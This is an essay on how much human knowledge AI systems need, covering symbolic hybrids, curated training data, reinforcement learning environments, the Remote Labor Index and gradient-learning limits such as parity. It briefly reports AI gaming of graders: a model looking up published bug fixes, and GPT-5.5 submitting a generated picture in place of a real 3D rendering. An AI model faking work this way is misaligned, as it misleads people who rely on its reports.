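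Lake and colleagues, unlike Chollet, take no position on whether a designer should install these abilities. In their view, a network could learn them from related tasks, as long as it did so before trying the tasks that depend on them. DeepMind researchers replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accepted all the ingredients, but wanted agents to learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible.

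One of their reasons is that physics and psychology are unusually easy to build in, because mature sciences of both already exist. They doubt that anyone could write equally detailed models of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Language models have since supported their view on dialogue and cooking by learning a good deal about both from text, without anyone writing a theory of either.

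Their other main example is handwriting. Lake and two colleagues had built a program that could learn a new character from a single example, using a hand-designed model of pen strokes. A DeepMind network could also produce new versions of a character after seeing it once, but Lake and colleagues objected that it needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke model depended on pretraining too, in the form of its designer's experience. The DeepMind network also worked on pictures of faces without changes to its design, whereas a model of pen strokes is specific to writing.

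Botvinick and colleagues also reject a blank slate and are willing to build in very general assumptions, for instance about how things combine and cause one another. They mention a network of this kind that learned how physical systems behave and could then handle different numbers of objects than were in its training data. They disagree with Lake and colleagues mostly about how specific the built-in knowledge should be, and suggest that the two groups may be on "slowly converging paths".

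### Knowledge that people can already state

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that teaching a network from examples may be wasteful, even when it can learn that way. He relies on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, and tacit knowledge, which they can't. People recognise faces without being able to explain how, so a machine has to learn that task from examples. But people can explain many of the things they designed themselves, such as company procedures.

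Kambhampati compares a system that has to learn such things from data to a new employee who refuses advice on standard operating procedures and insists on working them out by observation. The employee might discover hidden patterns in how the company works, but this would still be "a wildly inefficient way to be an employee". He cites anecdotal evidence that companies already turn written procedures into training data so that a network can learn the procedures from it. He also worries about oversight, since a doctor may struggle to check a diagnosis from a system that shares none of the doctor's concepts.

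Kambhampati criticises researchers who trained a network to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples even though the rules are simple. The example is imperfect because the rules determine which turns are legal, not which turns solve the cube. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot, which Marcus describes as a hybrid, suits Kambhampati's argument better. A conventional algorithm worked out the turns, for which people have explicit methods, and a network learned to move the robot's fingers, which is a tacit skill.

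Kambhampati's argument is about efficiency and oversight, so showing that a network eventually learned a task would not refute it. But written knowledge is often incomplete, as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were. Kambhampati accepts that explicit knowledge may be only a starting point for learning, and that nobody yet has a fully principled way to combine explicit knowledge with learning. People can also give a language model explicit knowledge as text, without changing its design.

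### Whether networks can learn to use symbols

The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun replied to Marcus in the magazine Noema in 2022. They agree that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, but deny that this ability has to be built in. They favour the view that symbols are mainly a cultural invention, which people learn to use through communication and cooperation. If so, a network could learn to use them from examples too.

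Gradient descent can't work back through a conventional symbol-manipulating module to adjust the network's weights, because the module works in discrete steps. Browning and LeCun fear that such a module would become a bottleneck and rule out solutions that programmers wouldn't have thought of. Sutton also opposes adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element, which he called "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American.

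Browning and LeCun argue that critics have repeatedly mistaken solvable problems for permanent limits. Networks in the 1960s couldn't handle non-linear functions, later ones were hard to train, and those of the 2010s needed too much hand-labelled data, but researchers solved each problem. This history does not guarantee that they will solve the next one. Browning and LeCun admit that the networks of 2022 were unreliable with symbols. The image generator DALL-E, for example, sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. They also reject the idea that scaling alone will produce human-like intelligence.

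They add that researchers have worked on hybrids since the 1980s, often with much worse results than plain networks. Lappin's review helps explain this mixed record by separating two designs. One, the "injective" model, puts symbolic structure into the network or its training data. The gains of 1 to 2% came mostly from adding grammatical trees to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers from before the chatbot era. When one team tested such models on text unlike their training data, the gain on one task rose to between 2 and 5%. That fits Marcus's view that structure helps most outside the range of the training examples, though the improvement is still modest.

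"Federative" models keep the network and the symbolic program separate and pass information between them. In one, a network reads the digits in pictures of sudoku grids and a logic program learns what makes a grid valid. This model needed much less training data than ordinary networks and performed better on rotated pictures. In another experiment, the language model GPT-4o did much better on problems such as finding the shortest route through several cities when it passed them to a conventional solver. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model, did not do well even with the solver. Lappin calls the advantage of federative models a conjecture and wants researchers to test both designs with current transformers.

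Several of Marcus's favourite hybrids, including AlphaGo, are closer to the federative design. So Lappin's evidence counts against putting symbols inside a network, but gives fairly good support to giving a network a symbolic program to work with.

### Marcus's record

In 2020 Marcus predicted that AI systems without detailed, structured internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". In one of his examples, GPT-2 was told that there were six frogs on a log, that two left and that three joined, and it put the total at seventeen. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay for Nautilus, suggested that scaling might already be near its limits and noted that deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Deep learning has since passed those limits, and by November 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus's 2020 prediction covered only systems without internal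 models, so he could say that later systems acquired them, but no designer had to write those models by hand.

In 2022 he also bet that AI in 2029 would still be unable to do five things (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). He loses if AI can do at least three of them (The Next Web, 2022). One is to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof, which runs to 250,000 pages, relied on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so this prediction now looks likely to fail, although a single proof doesn't establish that AI can convert any proof. Another is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, which many human programmers would also fail to do.

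*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a second bet, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The list again includes proof conversion, as well as Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof would not clearly meet that condition, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude over several months.

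Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote for Lean. He doubts that the method will work in medicine or business, where no program can check the answer. He had said much the same about a large set of mathematical results from OpenAI in October, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), and complained that the company had disclosed too little to judge how general its system was.

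His doubts about generality are reasonable, but they are a weaker claim than the original argument. Mathematics depends on operations over variables as much as any subject does, and it was supposed to be where networks most needed built-in symbols. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but Claude and Alpöge still had to find a proof.

Marcus's prediction that AI companies would come to use symbolic tools has held up better. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he claims that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, vindicates neurosymbolic AI. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it conventional if-then logic. He does not compare the agent's performance with and without this component, so it is unclear how much it contributes. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code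 around a network makes it a hybrid. Marcus has stronger evidence in the fact that language models now run programs to get exact answers. But the network often writes the program itself, which is the kind of learned symbol use that Browning and LeCun expected.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still find that large models have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning, and the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes many errors that researchers have found. The proof about YY and YZ still holds, but only for networks that meet its assumptions and have seen neither letter in training.

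## The case for supplying human knowledge as training data

People can also give a network knowledge without changing its design, by choosing what it trains on. Supporters of this third position agree with Sutton that the architecture should stay general, and with Marcus that a network needs a lot of human knowledge. They want to supply that knowledge through selected text, expert demonstrations and practice tasks. AI companies already work largely this way. Researchers still disagree about how well the companies' models do on things nobody taught them.

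### The human knowledge loophole

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* warns researchers against building in their own understanding of a problem. Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, points out that this warning leaves out the knowledge of everyone who writes or selects the training data. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers argues that language models work because of the scale of human data, not just the scale of computation. If so, they are poor evidence for Sutton's lesson, and Sutton also doubts that they support it.

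Rogers thinks readers of the essay went wrong by generalising from chess and Go. A Go program can generate as many games as its computer has time for, practise whichever positions it needs, and get equally good information throughout. Text has to be written by somebody first, developers must train on what exists instead of what they would like, and the quality depends on the writer's incentives. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge, while researchers have less control over what that knowledge contains.

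Rogers does not think model-written text solves the problem, because the model got its knowledge from people. This is too sweeping for subjects in which a computer can check the result. AlphaProof, for example, learned things from its formal proof system that were not in the human proofs it started with. But no program can provide that kind of check for most writing, such as advice on settling a quarrel with a neighbour.

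### Sampled examples instead of written rules

Developers now often choose training data by training models on different selections of text and keeping the selection that scores best on certain benchmarks. Rogers compares this to older AI, in which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and says that developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. For example, if someone decided that a system should recognise refund requests, a programmer might once have written a rule to detect them, whereas a data team would now collect several hundred such requests.

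Rogers also discusses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI reported results on it while having exclusive access to the data, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed that access. Rogers does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but even using them only to decide what other data to collect would count as deliberately supplying task-specific human knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 later reportedly did better without special access, so a good score did not require it.

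The main weakness of learning from samples is that they miss rare cases. Language roughly follows Zipf's law, which says that the r-th most common item occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. Suppose there are N patterns to learn and a developer samples n examples at random. The expected number of examples of pattern r is

$$\frac{n}{r\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

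With a million patterns and a million examples, the most common pattern appears about 69,000 times, and patterns ranked below about 69,000th appear less than once on average. If users' requests follow the same distribution, these rare patterns make up about 18% of requests. With ten times as many examples, patterns that appear less than once on average would make up about 2.5%.

The list of patterns in this calculation is finite, so enough data would cover even the rare cases. Rogers's claim that they will remain "forever out of our reach" depends on her further point that the world keeps changing, so new rare cases keep appearing. The calculation also assumes that a network must learn each pattern separately. A network that could work out rare patterns from common ones would need far fewer examples, so how serious the problem is depends on how well networks generalise.

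In practice, developers also do not know which patterns their data cover. When a model fails, they can add examples of that failure, but they can't tell what else is missing. Rogers expects developers to need human contributions indefinitely, and wants methods for tracing how much each person's data helped a model, so that contributors can get credit and have a reason to provide good data.

### How companies teach skills

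Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress in AI is really progress in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's data include vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling those on benchmarks. Llama 2 is probably better on obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Millidge bases his view on his experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence.

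AI companies now pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and show how they would reason to an answer, and the model learns to imitate them. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each.

Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts now work through many examples instead of supplying rules, and gradient descent finds what the examples have in common. This avoids some of the problems that Towell and Shavlik listed, since nobody has to write a complete set of rules or predict the effects of changing a rule. But it still takes a lot of expert labour. Millidge became slightly more pessimistic about how soon human-like AI would arrive, because a system with a human ability to learn would not need experts to cover every skill in turn.

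Much of this material goes into mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the final rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict text, but developers choose the text more carefully to teach particular skills.

Companies also teach skills through reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build these environments, for an FAQ published by the research group Epoch AI. An environment defines the actions a model can take and their effects. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program. In a copy of Excel, the instruction might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one. In a copy of Airbnb's website, the model might have to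 find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. One copy of a program like Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

The grader normally checks only the result, so nobody has to show the model which buttons to click. In this respect the method resembles the learning from experience that Sutton recommends. But people still decide which programs to copy, which tasks are worth practising and what counts as success.

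Developers also have to choose tasks of the right difficulty. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a task that the model always or never completes has no effect on its weights. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. When the rate reaches around 70%, developers may replace the task with a harder one, so the tasks form a curriculum. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because pretrained language models were already good enough to earn some reward, unlike the adding network that never guesses a right answer.

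Graders are hard to get right. A model asked to fix a bug may search for a published solution or look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders therefore need many rounds of checking before a high score reliably means that the model did the task. They also need people who know the work, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this knowledge matters more than machine learning skill when creating tasks.

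### The cost of teaching in advance

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a browser. Developers can reuse a copy for later models, and they feed records of earlier attempts back into mid-training. The prices vary widely:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
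| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes 64 attempts at each task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. Developers then reuse the task about five times. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that cheap tasks cost more in the end, but the calculation shows why a badly designed task can waste more money than it cost to write.

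The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, that would pay for a million tasks. Companies spend much more on computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this spending is hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like AI is near. People don't have to practice every program they might use before they start work. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves too, it is pointless to teach them Excel and web browsing in advance. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate about 95% of knowledge work, is not imminent.

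Robotics is his clearest example. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. If AI could learn as people do, robotics would largely be solved. Instead, companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a network to do it. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable. The network would have to learn how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then somebody would have to build another training process for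 the laboratory's next small task. A human assistant can pick up each task from a few comments. Patel says jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day, which vary between people and from one day to the next.

The dilemma depends heavily on the word "soon". A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still make money by teaching them to use spreadsheets now. Patel himself expects the ability to arrive gradually, with early versions in 2026 and a human level perhaps five to ten years after that. In the meantime, teaching in advance and learning on the job could complement each other. His argument therefore suggests that companies did not expect their next models to pick up economically valuable skills unaided, but it does not establish how far away human-like AI is.

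Some people have replied to Patel that companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make machines learn like people. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. That reasoning looks weaker now that models contribute to original research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest models helped solve two open problems in black hole physics, although neither was about how machines learn. Patel also doubted that companies were following this plan, because they were training models in skills that an AI researcher doesn't need, such as making a consultant's slides.

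### Teaching once and hoping for transfer

A better reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for a copy of a website, writes 200 tasks at $1,000 each and spends $2,400 per task on computation. The total of $700,000 comes to 70 cents per user if a million people use the skill, but a single laboratory would bear the whole cost if no one else needed it.

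Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much work consists of skills that many employers share. Teaching models those skills in advance makes sense even if they will one day learn on the job, just as it can make sense to hire someone who already knows Excel.

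Supplying human knowledge as training data would also make more sense if practice on one task improved performance on others. A network that has learned to check its work in a spreadsheet might also check a report. The evidence is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities than other tasks do. A researcher they interviewed wanted developers to design tasks that draw on common skills, which suggests that transfer depends partly on how people choose the tasks. Both views are impressions from people in the industry, not measurements.

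### The Remote Labor Index

If Patel is right that companies have to teach skills one at a time, progress should be slow on a test of very varied work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) presents such a test. It has 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project comes with a written brief, the files needed for the work and the result a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

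An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best of the six agents tested succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

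Scores then rose quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave the first large increase in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists later results:

| AI system | Projects completed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
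| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. This is strong evidence that people can quickly make general-purpose networks much better at a wide range of paid work. The scores don't show whether the models became better at unfamiliar tasks or were trained on more kinds of work.

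Mazeika and colleagues scored models only on the 230 projects they kept private, so the models probably had not memorised the answers. But the kinds of work are public. A developer could buy expert demonstrations of floor plans, jewellery design and animated advertisements without seeing the test. A model trained on those demonstrations might do well on a new floor plan but no better than before on a kind of work the developer had left out.

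Part of the early rise also came from changes in how people ran the test. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work so the first could revise it. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The Center says the critic improved results but does not report scores without it. The later increase from 17.9% to 41.3% within one family of models is harder to explain this way and probably reflects better training.

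The Center found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and testing a real-time game. Such gaps would be likely if training covered some skills and not others. They could also come from a general weakness in processing sound and moving images, which would affect many kinds of work at once.

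Some evidence counts against the idea that developers simply trained the models on similar projects with an automatic grader. The Center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper rendering of its crude 3D model. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this. Training against such a judge could reward models for faking work. But developers can still teach models by demonstration, and they may have better graders than the Center's.

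The index also leaves out much of what Patel described. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects whose brief and files contain all the necessary information, and excluded work that involves talking to a client or working on a team. None of the projects requires an agent to learn over several weeks how one laboratory prepares its slides.

Epoch AI's tests on its own employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, come closer because the models have to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including these two, met Epoch's standard for employees. This supports Patel's view that work inside a particular organisation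 is still difficult for AI. But developers probably didn't build practice tasks around Epoch's routines, so the 65% score also suggests that much of what the models learned elsewhere transfers.

To test whether a model generalises or needs direct practice, a developer could train two copies that differ only in their practice material. One would get demonstrations and environments for every kind of work in the index, and the other would get everything except architecture. If the first completed 40% of the architecture projects and the second completed 35%, most of the ability would have come from other training, but if the second completed only 5%, the model would have depended on direct practice. Millidge proposes a related experiment that trains older and newer network designs on older and newer data, using the same amount of computation. It would measure how much of the progress came from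 data, but not whether the newer data helped by teaching general skills or by resembling the test.

Developers could also publish which kinds of work they trained on, so that others could compare progress on those kinds with progress on the rest. A test of learning on the job would need to use procedures invented after the model finished training. The testers would count how many comments or corrections the model needed before it followed the procedures reliably, and compare that number with a new employee's.

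## Can a network find the steps when it is graded only on the answer?

Worked steps take a lot of effort to produce, because somebody has to write them or build a program that does. Goal-only training would avoid this effort if gradient descent could find the steps unaided. Researchers have mostly studied this with small artificial tasks whose steps they know exactly, so they can train one network with targets for the steps and another without.

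### Parity and the gradient

In the parity task, the input is a string of d bits (zeros and ones), and the network has to output whether the number of ones in a fixed set of positions is odd or even. If the positions are 1, 2 and 4, the answer for 1011 is "even", because those positions contain 1, 0 and 1. The training data includes many strings with their answers, but not the list of positions.

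Finding only some of the positions doesn't improve a network's accuracy on this task. A network that has found positions 1 and 2 but not 4 is right half the time, no better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer whenever it is a 1.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient therefore contains very little information about the target. Take a list H of candidate rules, any two of which agree on exactly half of all inputs, and pick one at random as the target. At any given setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the candidate rules measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is the target. It satisfies

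$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{|H|}$$

where |H| is the number of candidates and G limits how strongly the network's output responds, on average, to small changes in its weights.

With 30 bits there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets of positions. The typical difference between the gradient for the actual target and the average gradient is the square root of the variance, so it is at most G/32,768. The weights therefore move in almost the same direction whichever positions define the target. Rounding errors and the noise from using a limited sample easily hide this difference. The bound applies to every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't solve the problem.

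Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network large enough to represent any parity rule. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as they added bits to the input. At around 30 bits, it did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

The examples contain enough information to find the positions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that ordinary algebra can do this quickly, because each example acts as an equation and 30 independent equations are enough for 30 bits. The theorem also concerns a target picked at random from a long list. If the designer knows in advance that the rule is the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network (one that reads its input bit by bit) can learn it.

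### Two easy problems that are hard together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then combined parity with a simple vision problem. Each example had k small pictures, each of a straight line, and the network had to work out whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. The first part of the network gave each picture a score, and the second part combined the scores.

Goal-only training worked with one or two pictures. With three, it failed completely, even after 20,000 steps. A network also given targets for the slope of each line learned the task within 2,500 steps. Both halves of the problem are easy, but the slope of one line gives no information about the answer unless the network can already recognize the slopes of the others. The useful part of the gradient shrinks as the number of pictures grows. In measurements at the start of training, noise drowned it out with three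 or more pictures.

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) had found something similar with pictures of three Pentomino pieces, which resemble the blocks in Tetris. The task was to decide whether all three were the same shape, although each could be rotated or doubled in size. Support vector machines, decision trees and ordinary convolutional networks all had close to 50% error.

They then designed a network that applied the same small subnetwork to each of 64 patches of the picture and combined the results. They trained one version only on the final answer. For the other, they first trained the subnetwork to name the shape in each patch, an approach much like the hints of the 1990s.

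| Training pictures | Error with shape labels | Error with the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger network without the labels lowered the last figure to 6.7%. Gülçehre and Bengio blamed "effective local minima", places where training stalls although much better solutions exist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the cause in their own experiment was an uninformative gradient. Better training methods may get a network past a stall, but they can do little if the gradient contains almost no information.

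Better methods were enough to solve the Pentomino task without shape labels. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 100% accuracy with an ordinary five-layer network that had 98.5% fewer weights than the earlier one. They used newer general-purpose techniques, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers during training. On 80,000 pictures the error was 1%. Even a reproduction of the older model made progress once they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data, whereas Gülçehre and Bengio had used 20 for their main network without labels. When goal-only training fails in an experiment, it may therefore show only that current methods are limited or that the researchers stopped training too early.

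Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs. In one version, a picture contains eight symbols of up to four kinds, and the network must decide whether every symbol has a partner of the same kind. No run of any standard network got above 92% after training on 100 million pictures, and ResNet-34, a popular image network, averaged 79%. Their own network, TypeNet, got 100% with less than a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-34. It adds up how well each part of the picture matches a set of learned templates, which amounts to a rough count of the symbols.

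TypeNet's designers developed it after checking that a network could easily solve the task if given the symbol counts. Nobody labelled the symbols, so TypeNet learned from the answer alone, but its designers had already worked out that counting was the useful step. With 14 symbols of up to seven kinds, even TypeNet scored below 100%.

### Targets for every step

The theorem about gradients shows why training only on the answer can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that training with intermediate targets will succeed. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that such training succeeds for parity.

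In this version, the answer is the parity of a secret half of the d positions. With 32 bits, 16 positions matter, and the training text gives the parity of eight pairs of them, then of four groups of four, two groups of eight, and finally all 16, for a total of 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 targets. With these targets, a simple recurrent network can learn the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d. If it is trained on the final answer alone, the error stays near 50% unless the number of steps grows exponentially.

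The intermediate targets help because each one depends on only two earlier values. There are 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, but about 601 million ways to choose 16, so the targets replace one large search with 15 small ones. Mistakes also add up slowly. If the network gets each of the 15 steps wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Wies and colleagues confirmed the difference with a transformer the size of BERT-base. On the 32-bit task, the model learned nothing from answers alone in more than two million training steps, but it learned easily when given the intermediate targets.

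They then extended the proof to every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of simple logic gates, and the output of each gate can serve as a target. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. The result is very general, but anyone who can list the output of every gate already has a program for the task and may not need a network. It would be more useful to show that a few well-chosen targets are enough, but Wies and colleagues leave that question open.

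Their negative result for parity also applies only to gradient descent that uses the exact average gradient. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and it can learn parities efficiently if the network's starting weights are specially constructed. Nobody would choose such weights by chance, though, so constructing them is another way of building in knowledge.

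### When only a few bits matter

Training on the answer alone works better when only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, to compute the parity of two, three or four secret positions among as many as 30. The networks started from standard random weights, and nothing in their designs favoured rules with few relevant bits. Even so, every kind learned the task perfectly within 100,000 training steps in at least a fifth of its runs at some learning rate.

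This is consistent with the bound on the gradient. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the gradient for the actual target can differ from the average by as much as G/64.

The number of training steps still rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. When k of n bits matter, it grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If it were exactly nᵏ, going from three relevant bits to four among 30 would raise the number of steps from 27,000 to 810,000. Known lower bounds imply that no architecture could do much better with gradient descent if the gradients contain even a little noise.

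For most of a typical run, accuracy stays at about 50%, and then it suddenly jumps. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this is not a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. If the search were random, some of their million runs should have finished especially early, but none did. Runs with the same starting weights also took about the same time, even with different examples.

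They propose that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. For a single unit whose starting weights are all equal, the gap is of the order of

$$n^{-(k-1)/2}$$

which is about 1/30 for three relevant bits among 30. They could follow the progress by measuring how far the weights had moved, even while the accuracy was flat. So a developer who looks only at accuracy may give up on a network that is about to succeed, or keep paying for one that never will.

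### When a shortcut hides the difficult step

A network can fail to learn the most important step even when the answer contains every step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a route-finding task in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point. The network has to write down, stop by stop, the path that ends at a given goal. During training it is given the correct earlier stops, and after the first stop only one connection leads onwards, so it can predict the rest of the route by looking up one connection at a time.

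Only the first stop requires planning. Once the network has learned the lookups, it can learn to plan only from the first stop, and it ends up choosing that stop at random, so with five paths it is right about 20% of the time. This happened with 200,000 training examples, and to a pretrained model (GPT-2 large) as well as to smaller networks trained from random weights.

Finding the first stop takes several operations, and the network gets no credit unless all of them are right. With four possible operations at each of five steps, for example, only one of 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations would work. But writing the route backwards makes the task easy, because each stop has only one possible predecessor. Even networks with random starting weights learned this version. The training text contained the same stops as before, so the improvement came entirely from a person's knowledge of the right order.

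### Four-digit multiplication

Long multiplication is a more familiar task with hidden steps. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards, so the network started with the units digit, and compared three kinds of training:

| Training targets | Answers entirely correct |
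|---|---|
| The answer only | Under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed, and the answer | 100% |
| The answer and a running sum for each digit | 99% |

The network trained on answers alone got about 81% of individual digits right but almost never got a whole answer right. It did just as badly on the examples it had trained on, so it had not memorised them. A 12-layer network did no better.

To see what it was missing, number the digits from the right, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first number, b₀ that of the second and c₀ that of the answer. Digit k of the answer follows from

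$$\hat c_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here ĉₖ is the running sum, made up of the carry from the previous column and all the products that belong in this one. Its last digit is the digit of the answer, and the rest is the next carry, rₖ. The first carry, r₋₁, is zero. For 47 × 86 the calculation goes as follows:

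| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 4,042. With four-digit numbers, the units digit still depends on a single product, but the thousands digit, c₃, depends on four products in its own column and six more through the carry.

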